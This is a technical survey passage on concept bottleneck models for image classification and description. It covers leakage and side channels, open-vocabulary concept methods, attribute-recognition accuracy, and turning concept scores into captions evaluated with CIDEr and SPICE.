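A side channel is a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. Developers add one when they accept that the list of concepts is incomplete, to try to keep the missing information out of the concept scores. Havasi and colleagues added 100 unnamed yes-or-no units to their hard bird model. The model then matched the accuracy of a soft joint model when concepts were missing. Corrections still helped, though less when the model had only one or two groups of named attributes.

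The side channel also made the gap in the list measurable. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*),

the share of all the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. A score of 1 means the image adds nothing to them. They also trained a small network to estimate the unnamed units from the named concepts, so a user can switch the side channel off and get a less accurate prediction that rests on the concepts alone.

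*f* may learn to rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) adds a penalty for relying on the side channel, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for predictions that depend more on the named concepts.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and few people will accept a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. The label predictor therefore needs information that the concepts don't contain, and it is more sensible to control how that information reaches the predictor.

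Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the unnamed part of the representation holds all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Localisation means what a concept contributes to the answer stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. The training loss encourages both by also including the model's error on the task after every concept has been set to its true value.

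The main test used the bird dataset with only 22 attributes. A model with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the independent CBM, and predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded to corrections, while similar models without the extra loss term almost stopped responding to them. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent CBMs shared when trained from different random starting points.

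This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that the model remains understandable. Five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones determine the prediction in many cases, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from those unnamed units. Responding well to corrections doesn't prove that a model is understandable either, since CEMs can respond well because of leakage.

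Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the predicted species with the correct species. If nothing leaks, the concept scores fully explain why the model chose a species, even a wrong one, although an incomplete list can't explain why the bird belongs to its actual species.

The two conditions also guarantee less than they seemed to. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting a concept can still increase its error by any amount. A correction changes the concept but leaves the unnamed units unchanged, and *f* may predict badly from the new combination. The proof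 relies on a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show that such harm is common.

Verghese and colleagues found that corrections did more harm when the concept list was less complete. The extra loss term from the earlier paper reduced the harm once every concept had been corrected, but did not reliably prevent it when only some had been. Partial correction matters in practice because people are unlikely to check all 112 attributes for each photograph. They therefore added a penalty for any increase in error as corrections accumulate. Using both terms made harm from corrections substantially rarer and smaller, without reducing accuracy on the task or the concepts.

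*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, holding that leakage about the task can be useful if it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. This distinction makes sense for a user. Extra information about the species can make up for a concept missing from the list, while a "black wing" score that partly reflects the tail only makes the list harder to interpret.

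Parisini and colleagues are stricter, and give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the local tumour, such as its grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information without knowing it was there. A side channel would keep signs of spread separate from the grade, but the doctor still could not see what the channel contained. Parisini and colleagues advise training label predictors on the true concepts before building anything else. If even a flexible predictor is not accurate enough and no more concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuited to a concept-based model.

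## Attributes that are not on the list

A photograph may show a species that was not in a concept bottleneck model's training data, or a property that is missing from its concept list, such as a raised tail. Researchers have had a workable method for new species since 2009. New properties are much harder to handle, so researchers developed open-vocabulary models, which can score concepts that a user types in after training.

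### New classes from known attributes

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling trained a separate classifier for each attribute on photographs of some kinds of animal. They then recognised other kinds using a table from psychology that recorded how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. To add the zebra, a developer only needs its row, which shows stripes and hooves but no paws. *Attribute-Based Classification for Zero-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2013) notes that this takes no new training phase.

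The method of Lampert and colleagues gives each new class *z* the score

score(*z*) = ∏*ₘ* *p*(*aₘᶻ* | *x*) / *p*(*aₘᶻ*).

Here *aₘᶻ* is the table's entry, present or absent, for attribute *m* of class *z*. The numerator is the probability the attribute's classifier assigns to that entry for image *x*, and the denominator is how common the entry is among the training classes. The formula assumes that the attributes are independent and that the new classes are equally likely before the image is seen.

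Suppose the classifiers score a photograph 0.9 for yellow breast, 0.7 for black wing and 0.2 for hooked bill, as in the earlier example. Neither species C nor species D appeared in training. C has a yellow breast, black wings and a straight bill, and D is the same but without the yellow breast. The numerators are 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 for C and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056 for D, a ratio of nine to one. If only one training species in ten has a yellow breast, dividing by the denominators increases the ratio to 81 to one, because a high score for a rare attribute is stronger evidence than the same score for a common one.

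A CBM with an independently trained label predictor can learn a new species in much the same way, since *f* learns from lists of concepts, not images. Someone writes down the species' 112 attributes as zeros and ones and refits *f*. The method depends on describing the species in attributes the model can already score.

### No output unit for a new attribute

A standard CBM with no output unit for tail posture cannot report a raised tail, and a birdwatcher who notices one has nowhere to enter it. Debole and colleagues point out that developers can extend a standard CBM's list only by collecting human labels for each new concept. Adding one attribute to the bird collection would take 11,788 more labels, or about $470 at the 2009 price, and then more training. That is affordable for one attribute, but people describing birds freely will mention thousands of different things, and somebody has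 to think of each attribute before it can be labeled.

If an unlisted attribute such as tail posture doesn't help to predict the species or any listed concept, training doesn't push the network to preserve it, and the scores don't reflect it. If it does help, perhaps because wrens often hold their tails up, it can leak into the scores for listed concepts, especially under joint training. The "short tail" score might then rise whenever the bird holds its tail up. The user would see a wrong value for a listed attribute and no sign that another one was missing.

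### Adding phrases after training

CLIP can score any new phrase immediately, but using that score in the prediction without retraining the model is harder.

OpenCBM, which Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, introduced, trains a classifier first and brings in the concepts afterwards. During training, one loss pulls each photograph's features towards the average CLIP embedding of its species, while an ordinary linear classifier learns to identify the species from those features. The classifier's weights for class *c*, a vector **v***c*, therefore end up in roughly the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. A user then supplies *k* phrases with embeddings **t**₁ to **t***k*, and the method finds the coefficients α that minimise

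Σ*c* ‖**v***c* − Σ*ᵢ* α*cᵢ* **t***ᵢ*‖².

If **h** stands for the features of a photograph, the score for class *c* is

Σ*ᵢ* α*cᵢ* (**h** · **t***ᵢ*) + **h** · **R***c*.

The products **h** · **t***ᵢ* are the concept scores, and the coefficients are their weights. **R***c* is the residual, the part of the classifier's weights that the phrases do not reproduce. When the user adds or deletes a phrase, the method only has to re-solve the least-squares problem. It can also suggest phrases by searching a large list for the one closest in direction to the residual, adding it, and repeating until little of the residual is left.

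On the birds, OpenCBM scored 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary network of the same type. The 83.3% includes the residual, so it is the accuracy of the underlying classifier before any phrases were added. To test the phrases without the residual, Tan and colleagues drew random samples from LaBo's list of about 10,000 phrases.

| Phrases used | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
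| Species right | 44.1% | 61.1% | 64.0% | 80.3% | 82.9% |

An embedding from this version of CLIP has 1,024 numbers, and about that many phrases can work even if they are irrelevant, like the random strings Tapli and colleagues tested. The jump in accuracy may therefore come more from the number of phrases than from their meaning. For the yellow-breasted chat, the first suggestions for missing concepts included "tree" and "melodious song". Tan and colleagues hope such suggestions could inspire experts, but the classifier can't detect a song in a photograph.

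The evidence that the two spaces line up is better for species. When the team removed the direction of a species' name from the classifier's weights, accuracy on that species fell in about 174 of 200 cases. But the training may make a raised tail harder to detect. It pulls every photograph of a species towards the same point, which helps to separate species but probably weakens the differences between one wren and another.

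A zero-shot CBM does without training on the task altogether. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, collected noun phrases from large sets of image captions and filtered some 20 million of them down to about 5 million. For each photograph, their model retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the image's embedding **h**, and then finds the weights *w* that minimise

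‖**h** − Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* **t***ᵢ*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* |*wᵢ*|.

The second term drives most weights to zero. The weighted sum of the remaining phrases replaces the image, and the model chooses the class whose name is closest to that sum. One test photograph shows a West Highland white terrier among clothes and furnishings. The label-free CBM predicted "pajamas", based mainly on the concept "bath robe". The zero-shot model identified the breed correctly, and its phrases included "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and "cosy doggy jumper".

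The concept list thus differs for every image, which is much closer to what a description needs. On ImageNet, the model scored 62.7%, slightly above the 61.9% that CLIP reached by comparing the image with the class names. With a bank of only 45,000 phrases, less than a hundredth of the size, the model scored 61.5%, about one point lower. Class accuracy is evidently a poor measure of any benefit from a large bank.

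Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how accurately the models predicted concepts, using the 312 annotated bird attributes as the concept bank. The zero-shot model, which can score any phrase, got 60.5% right, about 11 points below the 71.6% of a CBM trained on the human labels. A CLIP-based model that needed training on the task got 45.6%. The trained CBM's figure is far below the 97% or so that Koh and colleagues reported, but they used the 112 cleaned attributes and a different network.

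#### Starting from a classifier that never saw text

OpenCBM and the zero-shot CBM both rely on CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) shows how to convert an existing image classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP. The method, U-F²-CBM, keeps the classifier frozen and trains a small network to map the classifier's features to a vector **f̃** in the embedding space of a text encoder trained only on text.

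The small network learns by imitation. The text encoder embeds a prompt for each class, such as "an image of a goldfish", and training adjusts the mapping until the similarities between **f̃** and the prompts reproduce the probabilities that the original classifier gave to the classes. This takes images but no labels. The text encoder then embeds 20,000 common English words, after a filter has removed class names, their synonyms and broader categories such as "fish". If the matrix *C* has one row per word and *U* has one row per class prompt, the class scores are

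*S* = (**f̃** *C*ᵀ)(*C* *U*ᵀ) = **f̃** (*C*ᵀ*C*) *U*ᵀ.

The first bracket holds the image's score for each word. The second holds the weights, which are the similarities between each word and each class name, so the label predictor needs no training either. The table gives the results on ImageNet for four of the 40 classifiers that the team converted.

| Classifier | Original | After mapping to text space | With 20,000 words as concepts |
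|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, large images | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

These losses are small, and the best of these models beat every CLIP-based CBM in the comparison. The predictions also depend on the word scores. In a test with ten classes and five concepts per class, setting the correct class's concepts to zero cut the converted ResNet50's accuracy from 96.8% to 76.0%.

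The equation shows why accuracy is again a poor test of the words. Sammani and colleagues observe that if *C*ᵀ*C* is the identity matrix, the words cancel out, leaving the feature-based classifier. The predicted class is also the same if *C*ᵀ*C* is a multiple of the identity, which is what a large set of embeddings spread evenly in all directions produces, whatever the words mean. Consistent with this, general English words reached 79.3% accuracy with ViT-B/16, while phrases that a language model had written for the ImageNet classes reached 76.4%.

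The words also get their scores indirectly. Training links a photograph only to its class name, such as "goldfish", and the text encoder places "orange" and "fins" near that name. Sammani and colleagues report that this can produce wrong associations when a class name has two meanings. Photographs of a drake, the male duck, get high scores for "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates "drake" more strongly with the musician. For the parrot called the African grey, the top words include "Tanzania" and "purple". They calculate that the wrong associations make up only about 0.01% of the total score and note that a concept list tailored to ImageNet reduces the problem.

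The same route could produce scores that look right. The top concept for a photograph of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues interpret this as a known bias of the classifier, since most training photographs of dumbbells include an arm. They may be right, but a text encoder would associate dumbbells with lifting arms even if the classifier had only ever seen dumbbells on a rack, so the score alone doesn't show whether the classifier has this bias.

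### Finding the features first and naming them later

An image encoder may not be able to detect the attribute a user types in. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces DN-CBM, a model that first identifies the distinctions CLIP's image encoder makes and then names them.

The tool is a sparse autoencoder. It expands an image embedding **a** into a much longer list of features, sets the negative ones to zero, and tries to rebuild the embedding from the rest. Training minimises

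‖**â** − **a**‖² + λ Σ*ⱼ* *zⱼ*,

where **â** is the rebuilt embedding and *zⱼ* is the activity of feature *j*. The second term keeps most features at zero for any one image. Each feature also has a fixed vector, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt embedding when active. DN-CBM names the feature after whichever of 20,000 common English words has the CLIP embedding closest to that vector. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the features. On ImageNet it reached 72.9%, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the same encoder's output.

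An attribute that nobody thought to list can get a unit this way, though the unit's name may be wrong. DN-CBM gave the name "bridges" to two features, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added the more precise terms to the vocabulary, DN-CBM used those instead. When they removed "bridge", it named the features "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of those types. The features stayed the same each time. A user who read "lisbon" as a reason for a prediction would be misled, even though the model had correctly detected a suspension bridge.

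Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the features by the images that activated them most. Features whose vectors were close to some word were usually consistent and well named. Those far from every word were often hard to interpret, and a few were consistent but had the wrong name. In a small check against human labels for photographs of scenes, the overlap between the model's attributes and the labelled ones was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP scored the attribute names directly. The autoencoder had not been trained on that collection, but the result still suggests that discovering features first does not, by itself, give more accurate attributes.

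A newer model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where DN-CBM also originated, divides the image into patches and assigns named concepts to each one. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), users can then see which regions a result is based on. That would help them notice when a "yellow breast" score comes from a flower.

#### Keeping only the features a task needs

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, too many for anyone to check. *AnyBottle* builds a short list from such a pool, guided by an unrestricted classifier that serves as a teacher. In each round, the method picks the images on which the current concept model is furthest from the teacher. It finds the patches that influence the teacher's output but not the concept model's, and shortlists the features that are active there. It then adds the feature with the highest value of

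*sⱼ* = ‖**c***ⱼ*ᵀ*R*‖ / ‖**c***ⱼ*‖,

where **c***ⱼ* lists the feature's activity on every image and *R* is the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen features can't yet account for. In one run on ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Once the list is complete, *AnyBottle* trains the final label predictor on randomly shortened versions of it, so the model can stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two features to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a harder photograph of a polar bear. On five of six image collections, a linear classifier on the same autoencoder used 16 to 60 times as many features as the finished lists. On the sixth, photographs of skin lesions, it used about twice as many.

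Naming comes last, when there are few enough features to examine properly. An automated agent can generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to a colour or a shape, but the paper still recommends that a person check the names. It also acknowledges that the method cannot find a concept missing from the pool and will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on.

Choosing features by how much they help classification is sensible for that task, but a user who wants a description may need features that this method omits. Even if the autoencoder had a perfect feature for raised tails, *AnyBottle* would leave it out unless the feature helped to tell the classes apart.

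### What an open vocabulary still depends on

All of these methods need a source of words. OpenCBM relies on the user or a search list, the zero-shot CBM on captions that people happened to write, and U-F²-CBM and DN-CBM on 20,000 single words, which can't express "brown tail held upright" as one concept. Cagliyan and colleagues raise the same objection to open-vocabulary CBMs in general, that someone still has to propose the concept set before or after training. This is the easiest limit to relax, because a developer can always add another phrase to the bank.

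A longer bank doesn't help if the text encoder represents the phrase wrongly, as it did with the drake. Even a perfect text encoder can't recover what the image encoder has discarded. A model that scores phrases by **h** · **t** represents each photograph only by **h**, a vector of a few hundred or few thousand numbers, so two photographs with the same **h** get the same score for every phrase. If the image encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a wren with its tail up and a wren with its tail down, no wording will separate them.

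The encoding preserves some attributes better than others. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025), in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, rendered artificial images of 67 kinds of everyday object and varied only their colour, size or texture. Vision-language models trained on web data, including CLIP, matched colour words to the images well but were weaker at telling sizes apart visually. Web captions probably mention colour far more often than small differences in size.

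### How accurately models recognise attributes

Newer vision-language models process an image together with a question and generate an answer, so they can handle requests that models limited to comparing two embeddings can't. On the attribute questions in *FewMMBench* (2026), which cover properties such as colour, material, texture and shape, the best models reached 87.8% accuracy without worked examples. Smaller models did much worse, and adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

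*NegT2IBench* (2026), which concerns image generators, separates colour from material and also tests negation. It uses vision-language models to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The table shows how the judges scored when they checked the elements of a prompt one at a time. "Negated" elements are those such as "not red".

| Judge | Colour | Colour, negated | Material | Material, negated |
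|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.2 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.8 | 75.5 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82.0 | 83.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.8 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.3 | 82.0 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

Material is clearly harder than colour for every judge. Negation barely changed the colour scores of three judges and lowered those of the other two by about eight points. It lowered comparison scores more, with Qwen3-VL-32B falling from 57.3 to 41.9. The same model also did worse when it judged a whole prompt at once, scoring 69.7 for colour and 58.9 for material. All five judges are open models of moderate size, so the strongest current systems would probably score higher.

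Negation is a more basic problem for models that only compare embeddings, and *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is one of several papers about it. A concept model can give "striped" a negative weight, and the zero-shot CBM prints "NOT" in front of such phrases. But the negative weight only means that subtracting the phrase's embedding helped to rebuild the image's embedding, not that the model detected an absence of stripes.

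The causes of error also seem to differ by attribute. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked a small vision-language model thousands of questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]?", covering 61 colour words, 45 material words and 11 words for states such as open or wet. For colours, a word's false-positive rate was related to how strongly the model favoured the word regardless of the image. For materials, the two were unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), while the signal from the image itself predicted the errors well (0.75). The paper tested a correction that reduced errors on colour and state but had no effect on material errors. Adjusting for the model's bias towards certain words won't help if the image features themselves suggest "metal" for a piece of glossy plastic.

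Even a fairly accurate model can be unreliable about rare attributes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a raised tail, and a model correctly classifies 88% of the photographs with raised tails and 88% of those without. It will detect 44 of the 50 raised tails but also wrongly detect one in 114 of the other 950 photographs, so nearly three in four of its detections will be wrong. These errors add up when the vocabulary is large. With 20,000 words and a false-positive rate of only 1%, a model would attach around 200 wrong words to each photograph.

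An open-vocabulary model will return a score for "raised tail" whether or not that score measures tails, so the user needs another way to check. The most direct test compares scores for photographs of the same species with the tail up and with the tail down, since a model can't pass it by recognising the species. A hundred labelled photographs might be enough, far fewer than the 11,788 a classic CBM would need, but each new phrase a user wants to rely on needs its own test.

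## From concept scores to sentences

Even if a model could reliably score every attribute on its list, including a raised tail, a program would still have to turn those scores into a description. Developers usually use a text generator for this, such as a set of sentence templates or a language model.

A list of yes-or-no attributes records only which attributes are present, and a description usually contains more than that. The number of possible outputs is not the obstacle, since 112 such attributes allow 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations.

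### What a list of concepts leaves out

Suppose a model has four concepts: "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains all four, and so does a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Both pictures get the scores (1, 1, 1, 1), so the text generator can't determine which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this matching of attributes to objects binding. The bird list mostly avoids the problem because its attributes name the part as well as the property ("black wing") and the labels for each photograph describe a single bird. The problem would return if a photograph showed two different birds.

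A developer can fix this by adding a concept for every pair, such as "red cube". With 50 attributes and 100 objects, that takes 5,000 concepts. Many descriptions also relate two things, as in "a red cube on a blue sphere". With 20 possible relations, the list grows to 5,000 × 20 × 5,000, or 500 million concepts. Relating a third object to the second brings it to 50 trillion. At four cents a label, labelling a single picture for all 500 million concepts would cost $20 million. Machine labels would be cheaper, but even one false positive per million labels would give each picture about 500 false statements.

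Ordinary language covers the same 500 million phrases with 170 words for attributes, objects and relations, plus a little grammar. Word order shows which attribute goes with which object. It also shows who does what to whom, so "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" mean different things even though they use the same three concepts.

Presence scores also don't show how many objects there are, since "bird" is present whether there is one bird or five. They don't show what is worth mentioning either, because a high score means only that the model is confident. A model may be almost certain that a bird has a black eye, which few people would bother to write down, while the worker who wrote that a bird's "brown tail sticks up" picked out something that made the photograph distinctive. The label predictor's weights don't help much, because they measure how useful an attribute is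 for identifying the species.

### A limit on what the text can report

Suppose the text *t* depends on the image *x* only through the concept scores *ĉ*. Then

*I*(*x*; *t*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *ĉ*),

where *I* is mutual information, as in the leakage scores. The text can't contain more information about the image than the scores do. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds for any text generator, however capable.

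If two photographs of wrens have identical concept scores, a language model writing from those scores alone has the same probability of writing any given sentence about either of them. It might still write that the tail is raised, because the scores describe a wren and wrens often hold their tails up. If 60% of the wrens in a collection had raised tails, a model that always wrote this would be right about those and wrong about the other 40%. The detail comes from what the model learned about wrens in training, and a reader can't distinguish it from one that came from the photograph.

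A developer who wants more detail can lengthen the concept list, pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, or give the generator a whole vector for each concept. Each of these can give the generator more information about the image but can also weaken the claim that the concept names explain the text. If a "black wing" score of 0.71 instead of 0.70 leads a language model to mention a raised tail, the name "black wing" does not explain why the tail is in the description. The risk is greater than in an ordinary CBM because a language model can pick up much subtler patterns in the scores than a linear label predictor can.

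Adding a well-tested "raised tail" score would improve the description and help to explain it. The dilemma arises because open-ended description needs far more concepts than anyone can test, and a long list of untested scores can encode the image regardless of what the concept names mean, as it did in the models that used random words as concepts.

### Sentences built from detections

Some early caption systems kept the text close to the named concepts. *Baby Talk* (Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues, 2011) used 24 detectors for objects such as dogs and chairs, six for "stuff" such as grass and sky, and 21 attribute classifiers. Hand-written functions scored 16 prepositions based on the positions of two regions.

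The system kept each attribute tied to its object by scoring the attributes separately for each detected region, so "brown" could apply to the sofa and not to the dog. A small vocabulary can then produce many statements, since 30 kinds of thing with 21 attributes give 630 pairs, and joining any two pairs with one of 16 prepositions gives about 6.4 million. But the intermediate step is now a set of regions whose number varies from picture to picture, rather than a fixed list of scores.

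A statistical model then chose the labels for all the regions together. It combined the detector scores with counts of how often people use the words together, taken from Flickr photo descriptions and Google searches. The model produced a set of triples, such as "white cloud, in, blue sky". The text generator had to use every word in the triples and could add only "gluing words" such as "there" and "is".

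Human judges gave the system's template-based sentences an average of 3.49 out of 4 for quality, and the image content in its triples 2.85. The system had no good way to decide what to leave out. One description included the sentence "The person is near the green grass, and in the chair." The system had correctly found a chair, green grass and a potted plant in the photograph, but the human description mentioned none of them.

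### How CIDEr and SPICE score a caption

Since a photograph has no single correct description, automatic measures usually compare a machine's caption with several human ones. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many of the caption's word sequences also occur in the human captions. Kulkarni and colleagues found almost no correlation between BLEU and their judges' ratings.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed giving more weight to rare sequences. For each sequence of one to four words, CIDEr multiplies its share of the sequences in the caption by

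log(number of images / number of images with that sequence in a human caption).

A sequence that people use for half of all images gets a factor of 0.69, and one they use for one image in 1,000 gets 6.9. The weights for a caption form a vector. CIDEr measures how closely this vector's direction matches that of each human caption's vector, then averages the results over the human captions and the four sequence lengths.

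*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a standard collection of everyday photographs with human captions, adopted a variant of the CIDEr metric called CIDEr-D. CIDEr-D penalises captions whose length differs from that of the human ones, limits the credit for repeated phrases and multiplies the result by 10. Papers often multiply the score by another 100, which makes the maximum 1,000. Human captions score only about 85 on this scale when compared with five others, because people describe the same photograph in different words.

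*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares captions by their content rather than their word sequences. It uses a parser to turn each caption into a set of objects, attributes and relations. The score is the F1 score for the overlap between the machine caption's set and the combined set from the human captions.

To see how the two measures treat a binding error, suppose the human caption is "a red cube next to a blue sphere" and the machine's is "a blue cube next to a red sphere".

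| Item in the human caption | In the machine's caption? |
|---|---|
| Cube | Yes |
| Sphere | Yes |
| Cube is red | No |
| Sphere is blue | No |
| Cube is next to sphere | Yes |

Three of the five items match, so SPICE is 0.6. Mentioning red in connection with the wrong object earns no partial credit. The basic version of CIDEr, before any multiplication, would be about 0.56 if every sequence were equally rare. All the single words match, but only one of the five four-word sequences does. The caption scores above 0.5 on both measures even though both colours are wrong. SPICE can also be calculated for attributes alone, which would give a score of zero here.

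Across 15 systems and a set of human captions, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with how often people judged a caption at least as good as a human one, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. But SPICE does not check grammar, and neither measure uses the image. A true detail that no human caption mentions, such as the potted plant, lowers the score. CIDEr measures how human-like a caption is, and Vedantam and colleagues acknowledged that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like."

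### Letting more of the image through

Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, drew their concepts from human captions. They trained detectors for the 1,000 most common words in the COCO captions, which account for over 92% of the words people used. The captions don't show where in the picture a word applies, so the training assumed that at least one region should match it. If *pⱼ* is the probability that region *j* matches the word, the probability for the whole picture is

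1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − *pⱼ*).

Two regions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 therefore give 0.8.

This partly solves the problem of what to mention, because a "dog" detector trained on captions learns to respond to dogs that people write about and not to dogs in the background. Training on captions works less well for words that describe relations or number. Average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks pictures with the word in their captions above those without it, was 41.4 for nouns and 20.7 for verbs. It was only 2.5 for "few" and 1.0 for "before".

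A language model then built sentences one word at a time, based on the preceding words and the detected words it had not yet used. It received one score per word for the whole picture, so the scores did not indicate which attributes belonged to which objects. If "red cube" were the more common phrase in the training captions, the model would tend to write it for both pictures of cubes and spheres.

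Fang and colleagues measured how much the detectors helped the language model predict the next word in a human caption. Without any image, general patterns of language narrowed the choice from thousands of words to the equivalent of 24 equally likely ones. The best detectors reduced this to 18. But captions written without the image had a BLEU score of only 1.2%, so a few content words matter more than this average suggests.

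The team also tested what happens when more information reaches the text.

| What the system used | BLEU | Judged at least as good as a human caption |
|---|---|---|
| Detected words | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Detected words and their scores | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| The same, plus a comparison with the whole image | 21.1% | 23.3% |
| The same, with a better image network and further training | 25.7% | 34.0% |

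Passing the scores to the language model helped considerably and probably did little damage to the explanation. The model was simple and used each score only to estimate how likely a detected word was to come next, so it could hardly have decoded hidden information from the exact values. The gain most likely came from distinguishing confident detections from doubtful ones.

The whole-image comparison bypasses the concept scores. It turns the image and each finished sentence into vectors and ranks sentences higher when their vectors are close to the image's. Its benefit in the third row is within the margin of error for the human judgements, but with the better image network it raised BLEU from 23.6% to 25.7%, a statistically significant gain. A reader can still trace the word "cat" to the cat detector, but can't trace why one sentence about a cat ranked above another.

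#### Slots for detected objects

By 2018, most captioning systems wrote directly from image features, without named concepts. In *Neural Baby Talk*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a puppy at a table with a cake. One such system captioned it "A dog is sitting on a couch with a toy." The system made this error without a concept bottleneck, so access to the whole image does not stop a language model from describing a common scene instead of the one shown.

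At each step, Lu and colleagues' system either writes an ordinary word or leaves a slot tied to a region of the image. For the puppy, it produces a template like "A ___ is sitting at a ___ with a ___." An object detector supplies the category for each slot, and a small network adjusts the word, for instance from "dog" to "puppy" or "puppies". The COCO version had 80 categories and 413 finer-grained words.

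Only the slot words come from named detections. The network that generates the rest, including "sitting", also receives unnamed image features, and these influence which regions get a slot. The system scored 107.2 on CIDEr. Up-Down, the best captioner in the comparison, scored 120.1 with better image features and 105.4 without them, so the slots did not noticeably reduce quality in a system that also received image features.

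Perfect detections raised the CIDEr score only to 108.9. In a harder test, the pictures showed pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. The system mentioned both objects in 42.4% of its captions. Giving it the correct objects and their locations raised this to 45.7%, so recognising both objects was evidently not enough for the system to mention them.

### Giving the top-scoring words to a language model

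Sammani and colleagues tested a modern version of this approach using the classifiers they had converted to score 20,000 common words. They added a list of common verbs and gave the top-scoring words, with their scores, to the language model GPT-4o-mini. In the prompt, they included six COCO captions as examples of style and instructed the model to base everything on the words and scores it received.

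The table compares the results with those of other systems on COCO. ZeroCap, an earlier method, steers a language model towards text that matches CLIP's embedding of the image, without training on COCO captions. Sammani and colleagues also tried this kind of steering with their own image vectors. The figures for Fang and colleagues and for human captions come from a different set of COCO test images.

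| Source of the text | Learned from COCO captions | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | No | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| Sammani and colleagues, image vector | No | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| Sammani and colleagues, top-scoring words | Six examples | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | 91.2 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | 107.2 | 20.1 |
| Up-Down | Yes | 120.1 | 21.4 |
| Human captions | – | 85.4 | – |

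The word-based captions beat ZeroCap, but Up-Down's CIDEr score from 2018 is more than six times theirs. Trained captioners have improved since then, so the gap today is probably wider. Much of the gap comes from style, because CIDEr rewards phrasing that a system can learn from hundreds of thousands of COCO captions. On SPICE, which ignores phrasing, Up-Down's score is about three times as high. The human row also shows that a higher CIDEr score doesn't necessarily mean better captions. Fang and colleagues' system outscored human captions, but people judged its captions at least as good as human ones only 34% of the time.

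These figures don't isolate the effect of the word bottleneck. The word-based captions scored slightly higher than those steered by the full image vector, but they also came from a much stronger language model that was given the six examples.

A cleaner comparison changes only the word list and keeps the classifier and language model the same. When Sammani and colleagues replaced the common words with the label-free CBM's list for ImageNet, CIDEr fell from 18.7 to 13.2 for one classifier and from 17.0 to 12.0 for another. They present the result as evidence that developers can tailor captions to a particular domain. The drop also shows how strongly the list limits the description, since each classifier supplied the same information both times.

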